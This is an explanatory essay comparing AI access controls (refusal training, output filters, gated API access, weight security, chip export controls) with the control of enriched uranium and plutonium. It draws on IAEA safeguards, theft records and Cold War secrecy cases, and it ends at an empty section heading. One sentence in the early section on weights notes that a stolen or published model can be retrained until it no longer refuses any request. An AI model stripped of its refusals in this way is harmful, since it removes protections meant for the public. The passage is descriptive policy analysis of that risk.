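# Controlling access to AI capabilities compared with controlling fissile material

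## What is being compared

Nuclear nonproliferation policy aims to stop nuclear weapons, or the means of making them, from reaching more states or groups. Its most concrete part is the control of fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that a nuclear bomb needs. Governments and AI companies increasingly use the word "nonproliferation" for limits on powerful AI models as well. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for misuse. These measures are called model safeguards, and developers who use them usually also require customers to access the model only through the developer's own servers.

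It matters whether restricting a model in this way resembles guarding plutonium, because the term "nonproliferation" implies a strong assurance. A group without fissile material cannot set off a nuclear bomb, however clever or well read its members are. People who hear model safeguards called nonproliferation will reasonably expect the same assurance, and may put less effort into defences for when the capability appears elsewhere. Conversely, someone who finds one point where the comparison fails may dismiss a control that was providing a useful delay.

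In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) calls the comparison ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debates and the media. Her examples include a 2024 report to the US Congress that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and the US energy secretary's description of the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Both of these are about building AI quickly, not restricting access to it.

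### Bomb material, model weights and answers

A nuclear bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough of the material is close enough together, each round of splitting sets off a larger one, and dozens of rounds happen in about a millionth of a second. Fissile material is material that can sustain this fast chain reaction.

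Fissile material for a bomb has to be manufactured. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. A bomb maker has to enrich the uranium, typically to around 90 per cent uranium-235, which takes a large plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and the bomb maker must then separate it chemically from intensely radioactive spent fuel. A bomb also needs explosives, electronics and a working design, but none of these can produce a nuclear explosion without the fissile material. That makes the material a natural place for controls, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that nobody has diverted it.

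An AI model, unlike fissile material, can be stored as a computer file. Training a large model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program gives good answers. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. They can also alter it, for instance by training it further until it no longer refuses any request. Models whose developers publish the weights are called open-weight models.

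Others offer gated access. The user types a question into an app, or sends it from another program through an API (a connection between programs), and the developer's servers run the model and send back the answer. The weights stay on those servers, so the user never holds any part of the model. A rough nuclear equivalent would be permission to exchange letters with a weapons laboratory. The letter writer would receive no uranium, and a clerk would read the mail in both directions and could stop the correspondence at any time.

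Economists call a good excludable if its holder can keep others from having it, and rival if one party's possession denies it to another. Plutonium is both. If a thief takes a kilogram from a laboratory, the laboratory no longer has it. Gated access to a model is excludable because the developer can close an account. Model weights on a well-defended server are also excludable, but they are not rival, because a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, and the owner may not notice. Once someone publishes the file, it is no longer excludable either.

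### Four candidates for "AI's uranium"

People who compare AI controls with nuclear ones often don't say which part of AI they are comparing to uranium. The candidates include the chips, the weights, access to a running model, and the knowledge in its answers.

The comparison with fissile material is most developed for chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors, few firms can make them, and a chip can be in only one country at a time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, several of which treat computing hardware as the counterpart of fissile material. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, argue that governments can control hardware more easily than data or algorithms because it is tangible and comes from a concentrated supply chain. They also acknowledge that chips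 emit no detectable radiation, and that releasing a model's trained weights creates a risk with no direct nuclear parallel, which could undermine controls on hardware.

Another mismatch is that a bomb uses up its plutonium, whereas a chip can train one model after another. In that respect, a chip looks more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself. The Irish Times (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, a comparison in which the chip corresponds to the finished bomb.

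Model weights are probably the closest equivalent to fissile material, since they carry the capability. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, a Romanian news site's summary of an analysis in *Foreign Affairs*, rightly objects that inspectors can track and account for bomb materials, while people can copy, transfer and adapt models. This makes guarding weights more like keeping a secret than guarding a stockpile. A thief who takes a kilogram of plutonium leaves the guards with the rest of the store to protect, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights once has all of them and can make as many further copies as there are chips to run them on.

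Account checks and most model safeguards govern access to a running model. A developer can withdraw that access in seconds, which no uranium supplier can do with uranium already delivered. But the purposes of the two controls are nearly opposite. Gibbons points out in the War on the Rocks article that nuclear-armed states go to great lengths to keep their weapons in their own custody, while AI companies depend on rapid and widespread distribution. ChatGPT has 100 million weekly users in India alone, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others* (2026). AI access controls have to let in that many people and still stop a handful of them, unlike controls designed to keep almost everyone out.

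The remaining item to compare is the knowledge in a model's answers. Anthropic works with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, to assess its models for "nuclear proliferation risks". The concern is that a model could give users dangerous technical knowledge. The same concern applies to biology. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes Amodei's January 2026 essay, which describes a "genius in everyone's pocket" that could walk an untrained person through making a biological weapon. According to Observer, Anthropic began running extra filters in mid-2025 to detect and block answers related to such weapons, and on some models these filters account for close to 5 per cent of running costs.

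Of the four, knowledge is the least like uranium. The developer can withhold an answer but cannot take it back once someone has read it, and the reader can share it for free. But even with perfect answers, someone trying to build a nuclear bomb still needs fissile material, so controls on the material can still prevent a bomb if controls on the knowledge fail. Whether there is a similar safeguard for an AI model's answers depends on the weapon.

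The comparison with fissile material depends on which part of AI is being controlled. The objection that nobody can email a kilogram of uranium is a good one when the comparison is with model weights, which can be sent electronically, but it is irrelevant to chips, which can't. The argument that AI has a chokepoint, as the bomb does, is about chips, and its conclusion does not carry over to a filter on a chatbot.

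### Who draws the comparison, and for what

Three heads of AI companies did much to popularize the comparison, but their original remarks were narrower than the versions people repeat.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the person most associated with an "IAEA for AI". He set out the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", meaning projects to build systems far beyond human ability. The agency would have authority over any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, limit how widely developers deploy their systems, and set security requirements. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable, and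 they wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to be exempt. The proposal covers inspecting the developers of future systems, not vetting the users of present ones.

Altman returned to the comparison at a summit in Delhi in February 2026, where he said the world may need something like the IAEA for "international coordination of AI", NDTV reports. In the same speech he warned that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". This warning fits poorly with the aim of nuclear nonproliferation, which is to limit how many countries have nuclear weapons.

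Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more tentative. In an October 2023 interview with the Guardian, he proposed starting with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which produces scientific reports, then adding an international research centre for AI safety modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. An equivalent of the IAEA, to do audits, would "maybe" follow "one day" (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*; excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*). The detailed plan he published in July 2026 was no longer modelled on a nuclear body. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) likens the proposed organisation to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Leading AI firms would fund the organisation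 and submit their models to it for up to 30 days of review.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that "there may come a time, perhaps relatively soon" when nuclear materials that could go into a bomb are a better comparison for the leading AI systems than cars or aircraft. Digi24 leaves out this qualification and reports that he described the most powerful models as such materials. For now, Amodei thinks the best analogy is to cars, airplanes or drugs, and he proposes a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory outside testing, strong security for model weights, and government power to block releases. He explicitly declines to design rules for the nuclear-like stage yet.

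None of these remarks is a claim that refusing a user's question, or checking who the user is, works like guarding uranium. The strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues, which Hatz also covers, comes closer to that claim. It makes preventing the spread of dangerous AI to rogue actors a national aim, and groups chip controls, protection of model weights and technical barriers to misuse together as means to that aim.

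The differences between AI and fissile material matter when a control on AI is called nonproliferation, because that is a claim about what the control will deliver. Hatz accepts that carrying a policy directly from one field to the other requires close similarity, but argues that an analogy can be useful without it, because nuclear history also supplies concepts, warnings about what will fail, and precedents for ambitious proposals. For example, Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* takes from the Manhattan Project only the habit of testing a frightening hypothesis by calculation, as physicists did in 1942 when they checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. That lesson applies even if AI has no counterpart to uranium.

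### Five questions for any control

Control of fissile material works because the material has a few specific properties. One can ask whether each property also holds for anything else that a government or company tries to control.

1. **Is the controlled thing scarce?** If it is hard to make, then guarding the existing stock and the few places that produce it covers most of the future supply as well. Enriched uranium passes easily, and so, for now, do the most advanced chips. Weights are expensive to produce the first time, but scarcity of this sort can wear off. OpenAI was already writing in 2023 that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year while the number of builders grows.

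2. **Can it be copied?** Nobody can copy plutonium; more of it means more reactor time and more chemical separation. Copying a file of weights takes a storage device and some patience, and copying an answer takes a few keystrokes. For a thing that people can copy, the number of thefts matters much less than whether there has been one.

3. **Can it be counted?** Inspectors can measure nuclear material and compare the result with the owner's books. With weights, an auditor can at best count the copies that the developer knows about. Gated access looks better here, since the developer can log every account and every request, but a count of requests is not a measure of how much dangerous help anyone got. A thousand harmless questions and one harmful one come to a thousand and one.

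4. **Can a loss be detected and reversed?** These can come apart. Missing plutonium leaves a gap in the stock, and the police can in principle seize it and put it back. Copied weights leave no gap, and nobody can recall them once they are on the internet. With gated access, a developer that spots a misused account can close it at once, although whatever the user has already learned stays learned.

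5. **Does the weapon need it?** Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, so a group that cannot get any is stuck. People broke into computer networks and grew dangerous pathogens long before they had AI models to help them, so for those purposes a model may make an attack cheaper, faster or open to less skilled people without being necessary to it. This question sets a ceiling on the value of good answers to the other four. A perfectly guarded ingredient denies the weapon only to people who have no way to do without it, and for everyone else the guard adds cost or delay.

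## How enriched uranium and plutonium are controlled

The last of those five questions is easy to answer for fissile material. Every type of nuclear explosive, including thermonuclear weapons, needs it, as Friess, Kütt and colleagues note in a survey of world stocks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). How well governments can keep the material from people who want it depends on how hard it is to make and whether anyone would notice if some went missing.

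### Why few countries can make it

Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, ordinary reactor fuel contains 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and any highly enriched uranium, not only the 90 per cent kind, could be used in a weapon by someone with enough of it and enough expertise. Modern plants enrich uranium in centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas at very high speed. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so a plant needs thousands.

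Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from spent fuel. A plant like UP3 in France, which can take 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, has to process around 8 tonnes of plutonium along with nearly a billion curies of other radioactive material (Bourgeois, 2000, *Engineering specificity*). Nobody can safely stand near that material, so the operators work by remote control from behind thick shielding.

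The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Fissile material stocks* lists fourteen countries that operate enrichment plants and five (France, Russia, Japan, India and China) that separate plutonium from power-reactor fuel. The fourteen include Pakistan, North Korea and Iran, so a government willing to spend years on the effort can build an enrichment plant. No terrorist group has come close to building a plant for enrichment or plutonium separation.

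Some of these plants are much harder to hide than others. The first American enrichment plants were among the largest buildings in the world and used as much electricity as a city. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect downwind. Centrifuge plants are the easiest to hide because they are compact, use modest power and emit very little. Iran was building one at Natanz when an exile group exposed it in 2002.

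Even an enrichment plant that everyone knows about can be a risk, because enriching uranium to 5 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that some owners of large commercial centrifuge plants will be tempted to use a small fraction of their capacity to make bomb material, and that governments should forbid such plants unless there are highly credible assurances that this won't happen.

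### Declaring, measuring and guarding

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check its nuclear material. The inspectors have no power to stop a government from diverting material. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) describes their core purpose as detecting diversion early enough to matter.

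A state with a comprehensive agreement must first declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and place it under IAEA safeguards. Before material enters a plant, the state must also describe the plant in detail, including its layout, the quantities of material, and the route the material takes through the building. For example, a questionnaire for reprocessing plants on the website of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes questions about how much waste the plant generates each month, how the operator recovers or disposes of it, and where on the flow diagram the operator takes measurements. Mines are exempt from the full procedures, which begin once the uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

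The operator then measures what comes in, what goes out and what remains. Markin lists three aims for this accounting: to confirm that all the material is there, to detect a loss in good time, and to estimate how much is missing and from where. Periodically the operator draws up a balance:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Between measurements, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera footage shows that nobody has touched it, they don't need to measure the contents again. They also compare the operator's books with the reports sent to the IAEA in Vienna, count items, take samples for chemical analysis, and wipe surfaces for particles that would reveal undeclared work. Some inspections take place at very short notice (IAEA, 2022).

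The state that holds the material is responsible for guarding it against theft, with measures such as fences and armed guards. The IAEA recommends the strictest protection for 2 kg or more of plutonium, or for highly enriched uranium containing 5 kg or more of uranium-235. IAEA safeguards are separate and are meant to detect whether the state itself is diverting material.

Supplier countries also control nuclear exports. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines include a "trigger list" of reactors, reprocessing plants, enrichment equipment and related technology. Members agree to export these to states without nuclear weapons only under conditions that include IAEA safeguards and physical protection. A second list covers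 dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also be a major help in making a bomb.

### How much, and how soon

To decide how often to inspect, the IAEA measures missing material against the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each form of material into finished metal components.

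| Form of the material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, as oxides, mixtures or scrap | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

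The IAEA's customary goals for detecting a sudden diversion loosely follow these times. The goals are about a month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month, but a state could convert plutonium metal into weapon components in about ten days. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Make US-Japanese Nuclear Cooperation Stable Again* argues that no system of inspection can give useful warning about separated plutonium, because an industrial country that had prepared in secret could probably arm weapons within weeks of taking it. The IAEA's conversion estimate applies to a state that has already built and tested everything else it needs, so a less prepared government would take longer. But the objection seems right about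 the most important case, a capable state that has a store of plutonium and has planned how to use it. Inspection is a deterrent to such a state and perhaps alerts other governments, but it may not give them time to respond.

The IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium is also disputed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Changing the figure is therefore a political question among the member states as well as a technical one.

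### A balance that doesn't close

If a plant about the size of UP3 separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and its measurements over the year carry an uncertainty of 1 per cent, that uncertainty amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An honest operator's books could show 80 kg too little or too much at the end of the year, so nobody could tell from the books alone whether anyone had taken plutonium.

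British Nuclear Fuels, a state-owned company that reprocessed fuel at Sellafield, had to explain discrepancies in its figures to the public. In a statement reported by the news site edie, it attributed them to measurement uncertainty, said that some years showed gains and others losses, and compared itself to gold refiners, whose yield never quite matches the estimate.

Inspectors can be confident of detecting only thefts much larger than 80 kg. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, the measured discrepancy will be within 80 kg of zero in about two-thirds of years without a theft. To limit false alarms to one such year in twenty, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 130 kg. A theft would then have to be around 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for them to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence would require a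 measurement uncertainty of about 0.03 per cent.

Drawing up the balance more often solves part of the problem. In a month the plant separates about 670 kg, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kg. A monthly balance therefore has a much better chance of exposing someone who removes a large amount at once. It is less effective against the removal of small amounts over a long period, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. If the monthly errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the uncertainty for the year would fall to about 23 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error every month, and twelve of those errors add up to the original 80 kg.

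Inspectors at large reprocessing plants therefore supplement the material balance with other checks. During construction, while the pipework is still visible, they compare it with the drawings and look for any line that could carry plutonium out unnoticed. Once the plant is running, they monitor the level and density of the liquid in the tanks, take their own samples, and watch the exits with cameras and radiation detectors. They also stay on site while the plant operates, instead of visiting a few times a year. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) describes safeguarding the Rokkasho plant in Japan as the most challenging such task the IAEA had faced, and lists features that the plant's designers introduced to make the inspectors' work easier. These measures make theft much harder, but they cannot guarantee that fewer than 8 kg of plutonium are missing.

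### What exists and what has gone missing

At the beginning of 2025 the world held about 1,810 tonnes of weapon-usable material, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). About 1,240 tonnes of this was highly enriched uranium, most of it in weapons or available for them. The other 570 tonnes was separated plutonium, of which about 430 tonnes came from civilian programmes or fell under pledges not to use it in weapons. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns 44.4 tonnes of plutonium, more than 5,500 significant quantities. Nearly half of that is stored in Britain, according to the panel's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

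In its 2023 index, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, counted 22 countries with at least a kilogram of such material, down from more than 50 in the early 1990s.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that about 8 tonnes of the uranium and 165 tonnes of the plutonium are under international inspection or monitoring, less than a tenth of the combined total. Nuclear-armed states oversee most of the rest themselves, and outsiders have to estimate how much they have. SIPRI finds that these states are becoming less open about their arsenals. The New START treaty, which produced official data on American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. These states' own records also have gaps. The panel once found that the US government's database of nuclear material omitted recent measurements of the plutonium in its waste.

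The record of thefts is mostly reassuring about bomb material. Most of the lost or stolen items are radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion, and thieves often want them for scrap metal. Countries reported 4,626 incidents to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database between 1993 and 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts (Nuclear News, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). According to Nuclear Engineering International, almost 55 per cent of the thefts happened in transit, when material is hardest to protect, and in most of those cases the material has not been recovered.

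Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that only 14 per cent of all the incidents involved nuclear material of any kind. The last seizure of potentially weapon-usable material in kilogram quantities was in 1994, and most seizures since have been of grams. *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, a table from a 2002 report to the US Congress, lists a July 2001 case in which police in France found about 5 grams of uranium enriched to around 80 per cent. A significant quantity would be more than 6,000 times that amount.

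The database can miss cases because reporting is voluntary, and nobody knows how many sales succeeded. A fact sheet from the IAEA (2019) lists 12 trafficking cases involving highly enriched uranium and two involving plutonium up to 2018, and notes that some of the seized material appeared to be samples from larger unsecured stockpiles.

### Taking material back

Fissile material can be physically removed even after it has been stolen or abandoned, and governments have removed a great deal of it. The largest effort followed the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, which left weapons and bomb material in several new countries with little money to guard them. A programme named after the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar paid to secure and dismantle them. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all the nuclear warheads on their territory to Russia.

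Kazakhstan also had about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium at a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, left over from a Soviet programme to make submarine fuel. Its government told American officials about it, and in the autumn of 1994 a US team spent several weeks packing the uranium and flew it to Tennessee. This operation, Project Sapphire, removed more than 20 significant quantities.

A plant can down-blend highly enriched uranium by mixing it with uranium containing little uranium-235. It takes about 22 kg of natural uranium to dilute a kilogram at 90 per cent to the level of reactor fuel. Anyone who wanted to use the mixture in a bomb would have to enrich it again. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia down-blended 500 tonnes from its weapons and sold the result as fuel for American power stations.

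Plutonium is harder to dispose of than enriched uranium, because almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes can be used in a weapon. A government has to burn it in a reactor or mix it with other material and bury it. The United States and Russia agreed to dispose of part of their surplus, but Russia suspended its participation in 2016 and formally withdrew in October 2025, the International Panel on Fissile Materials reports. The United States ended its own dilute-and-dispose programme in May 2025 and offered the plutonium to industry. France now says it will, if necessary, build new weapons with material from those it retired in the 1990s. A country that keeps its surplus can later decide to use it in weapons, which is a good reason to prefer destroying the material to relying on a pledge not to use it.

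### The states that armed anyway

In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons within a decade. Nine have them today. An essay on the nuclear analogy, published in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, argues that the NPT and the IAEA usually get too much credit for this. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their weapons programs under heavy American pressure, and Libya stopped under American and British pressure. Cost helped persuade Sweden and Switzerland to stop, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons because they wanted them badly enough to accept the consequences.

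India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. The IAEA inspects only particular items in those countries, and for 2024 it concluded that the items had "remained in peaceful activities", as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. That is compatible with all three having nuclear weapons, because the conclusion doesn't cover the plants that supply them. (Pakistan's route to enrichment ran through stolen centrifuge designs, a failure of secrecy more than of guarding material.)

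Other failures occurred in states that had joined the treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run an extensive covert weapons programme, partly close to sites they had been visiting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). An Israeli air strike had destroyed an Iraqi reactor ten years earlier but had not ended Iraq's nuclear ambitions. The IAEA had been checking that states' declarations were correct but had little ability to check that they were complete. It responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

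Inspectors can quickly lose track of a stock, as happened in Iran. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, roughly ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and in the months afterwards inspectors could not confirm where the uranium was.

Minval's essay also attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to luck, citing the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. This is a fair point about deterrence but a weak objection to controls on fissile material, which were never meant to restrain countries that already had the bomb. The argument about pressure and cost is a stronger objection because it directly concerns the spread of weapons.

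### Which features did the work

Even if that argument is right, the difficulty of making fissile material still deserves much of the credit. It is largely what makes a weapons programme expensive, so it was part of the reason Sweden and Switzerland balked at the cost. It also gave other countries a way to intervene. In the 1970s South Korea was trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France, and the United States pressed both governments until the sale fell through. If South Korea could have made plutonium in an ordinary laboratory, the United States would have had little to block.

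Scarcity of fissile material mostly delays a state that wants a weapon, which can be enough if the government changes or loses interest. It is a stronger barrier to terrorist groups. A group that cannot build a plant to produce the material has to steal or buy it, so its chances depend on how well a limited number of owners guard their stocks. People associate this stronger assurance with nonproliferation, and it depends more on vaults and armed guards than on the IAEA.

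Recovering enriched uranium from Ust-Kamenogorsk was worth paying for because nobody can copy uranium, so there were no duplicates to track down. The flights that carried out 600 kg reduced Kazakhstan's stock by that amount.

The ability to measure fissile material has contributed less to controlling it than its reputation suggests, because much of the material is outside inspection and large plants' accounts are imprecise. It is still an advantage, and one reason Sastry, Heim and colleagues favour controls on AI chips, which they call detectable, excludable and quantifiable in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Measurement can expose a false declaration even by a hostile government. In 1992, for example, IAEA investigations revealed that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced.

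Other governments' response to such a finding is a political matter, and Panda considers politics, more than technology, the main obstacle to nuclear verification. North Korea did not test a bomb until 2006, fourteen years after the finding. In that time, other governments tried negotiation, a supply of fuel oil and the threat of sanctions, but none of these efforts lasted. In June 2026 the International Panel on Fissile Materials reported a new enrichment facility in North Korea.

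## Attempts to keep nuclear weapons knowledge secret

The United States was trying to keep nuclear weapons knowledge secret well before there was an IAEA to keep track of uranium. It has used classification, court orders and, since 2025, a filter that screens conversations with a chatbot. Much of the knowledge got out anyway, though it is harder to say how much it helped the people who obtained it.

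### Secret from the moment of creation

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of fissile material is secret as soon as someone produces it, unless the government has declassified it. The act calls this information "restricted data", and lawyers call it "born secret". Other government information normally starts out open and becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

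Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule on restricted data applies no matter how the information was produced, or whether it came from a government laboratory, a private company, or an undergraduate working alone. Anyone who passes on restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, can go to prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to block such a disclosure before it happens.

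Some of the most important information was disclosed before Congress passed the Act. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch and a detailed description of the first bomb. Two months later the US government published its own account of the bomb project, the Smyth Report. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* mentions a 1946 news report that a high-school physics teacher had used the Smyth Report to calculate the size of an atomic bomb.

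### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s, American analysts worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state would build a bomb next. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether such a country could design a bomb without access to secrets. It assigned the design to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of the three had worked on weapons, and Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics.

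Their task was to produce a "credible" design with a "militarily significant" yield (the energy of the explosion). The operating rules, printed in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), allowed them to use any unclassified source they could find and required them to conscientiously avoid classified information. They could ask for help with literature searches and calculations. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton (1967) told colleagues at the State Department that the laboratory's computers had run some of the calculations.

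The physicists worked in a laboratory where many people knew the answers, so every exchange about the project had to be in writing, in case a facial expression gave something away. The staff answered only what the physicists asked. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) compares the staff to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether this road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

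The experiment ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test, in which the staff told the physicists how their bomb would have performed. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that has published the declassified records, Dobson later recalled hearing that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The work had taken about three person-years, nearly half of which went into the final report and other documentation.

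The physicists did not build anything, however. The rules told them to assume that any material could be made into any shape, so they did not have to solve the problems of fabrication and procurement. The organisers also excluded the production of fissile material from the exercise. The final report estimated that a facility to produce 50 kg of plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus around $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff, and it named plutonium production as the major expense of the weapon.

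Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design thought confidence in its expected yield was unwarranted. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the reports, suggested that not just any three physicists could have produced it. He placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Still, the experiment establishes that by the mid-1960s secrecy could not prevent a few talented people from producing a plausible design on paper in a few years.

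The government classified the physicists' work, as the law required. The briefing was labeled Secret-Restricted Data, although everything in it came from unclassified sources, and someone joked that the right label would be "Unclassified-Restricted Data". Frank could say publicly that the physicists had used only open sources and had succeeded, but almost any further detail was secret.

### When public pieces add up

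When the Department of Energy released the reports decades later, its reviewers blacked out the list of publications that the physicists had consulted. Every item was unclassified, but with the list an Nth country would have known which of thousands of publications were worth reading, and could have saved months of work.

The compilation problem is that pieces of information that are harmless separately can be dangerous once someone has selected and combined them. This complicates any system of secrecy, because a censor who checks one document at a time will find nothing to remove. The alternative is to restrict what people may do with public information, as the born-secret rule does.

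In 1976 the government applied that rule to a paper by John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who had described an atomic bomb using public information. It classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute. Phillips had hoped that showing an average student could describe a bomb would force the government to guard plutonium better. Freeman Dyson, the physicist who supervised him, later wrote that the design was too sketchy for anyone to say whether it would explode. But he was frightened by how easily Phillips had gathered the information.

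The rule's main court test came three years later. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and worked out an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. When a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, prepared to publish it, the government sued. It accepted that the scientific information was already public, but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

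In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against publication while the case continued. He worried that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he didn't think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industrial base. Delaying a weapon is a more modest aim than preventing one altogether, and is probably the most that secrecy about design could have achieved.

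The lawsuit made the secret harder to keep. MacKenzie writes that it in effect officially confirmed some of Morland's inferences and turned the collection of hydrogen bomb information into a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a mistakenly declassified 1956 weapons report on the public shelves of the library at Los Alamos.

In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a long letter about the hydrogen bomb by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied the subject as a hobby. The letter contained much of what the government was trying to suppress, so an order against *The Progressive* could no longer keep that information secret. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article that November. No appeals court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is compatible with freedom of the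 press.

A filter on documents can't catch leaks through the kind of confirmation that MacKenzie describes. Dobson, one of the Livermore physicists, had described a similar effect in a record of possible leaks inside the laboratory. He wrote that the remarks he had overheard were informative only because he knew that the speakers knew about weapons. When the government sued over Morland's guesses, it told every reader that some of them were worth protecting.

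### The centrifuge drawings

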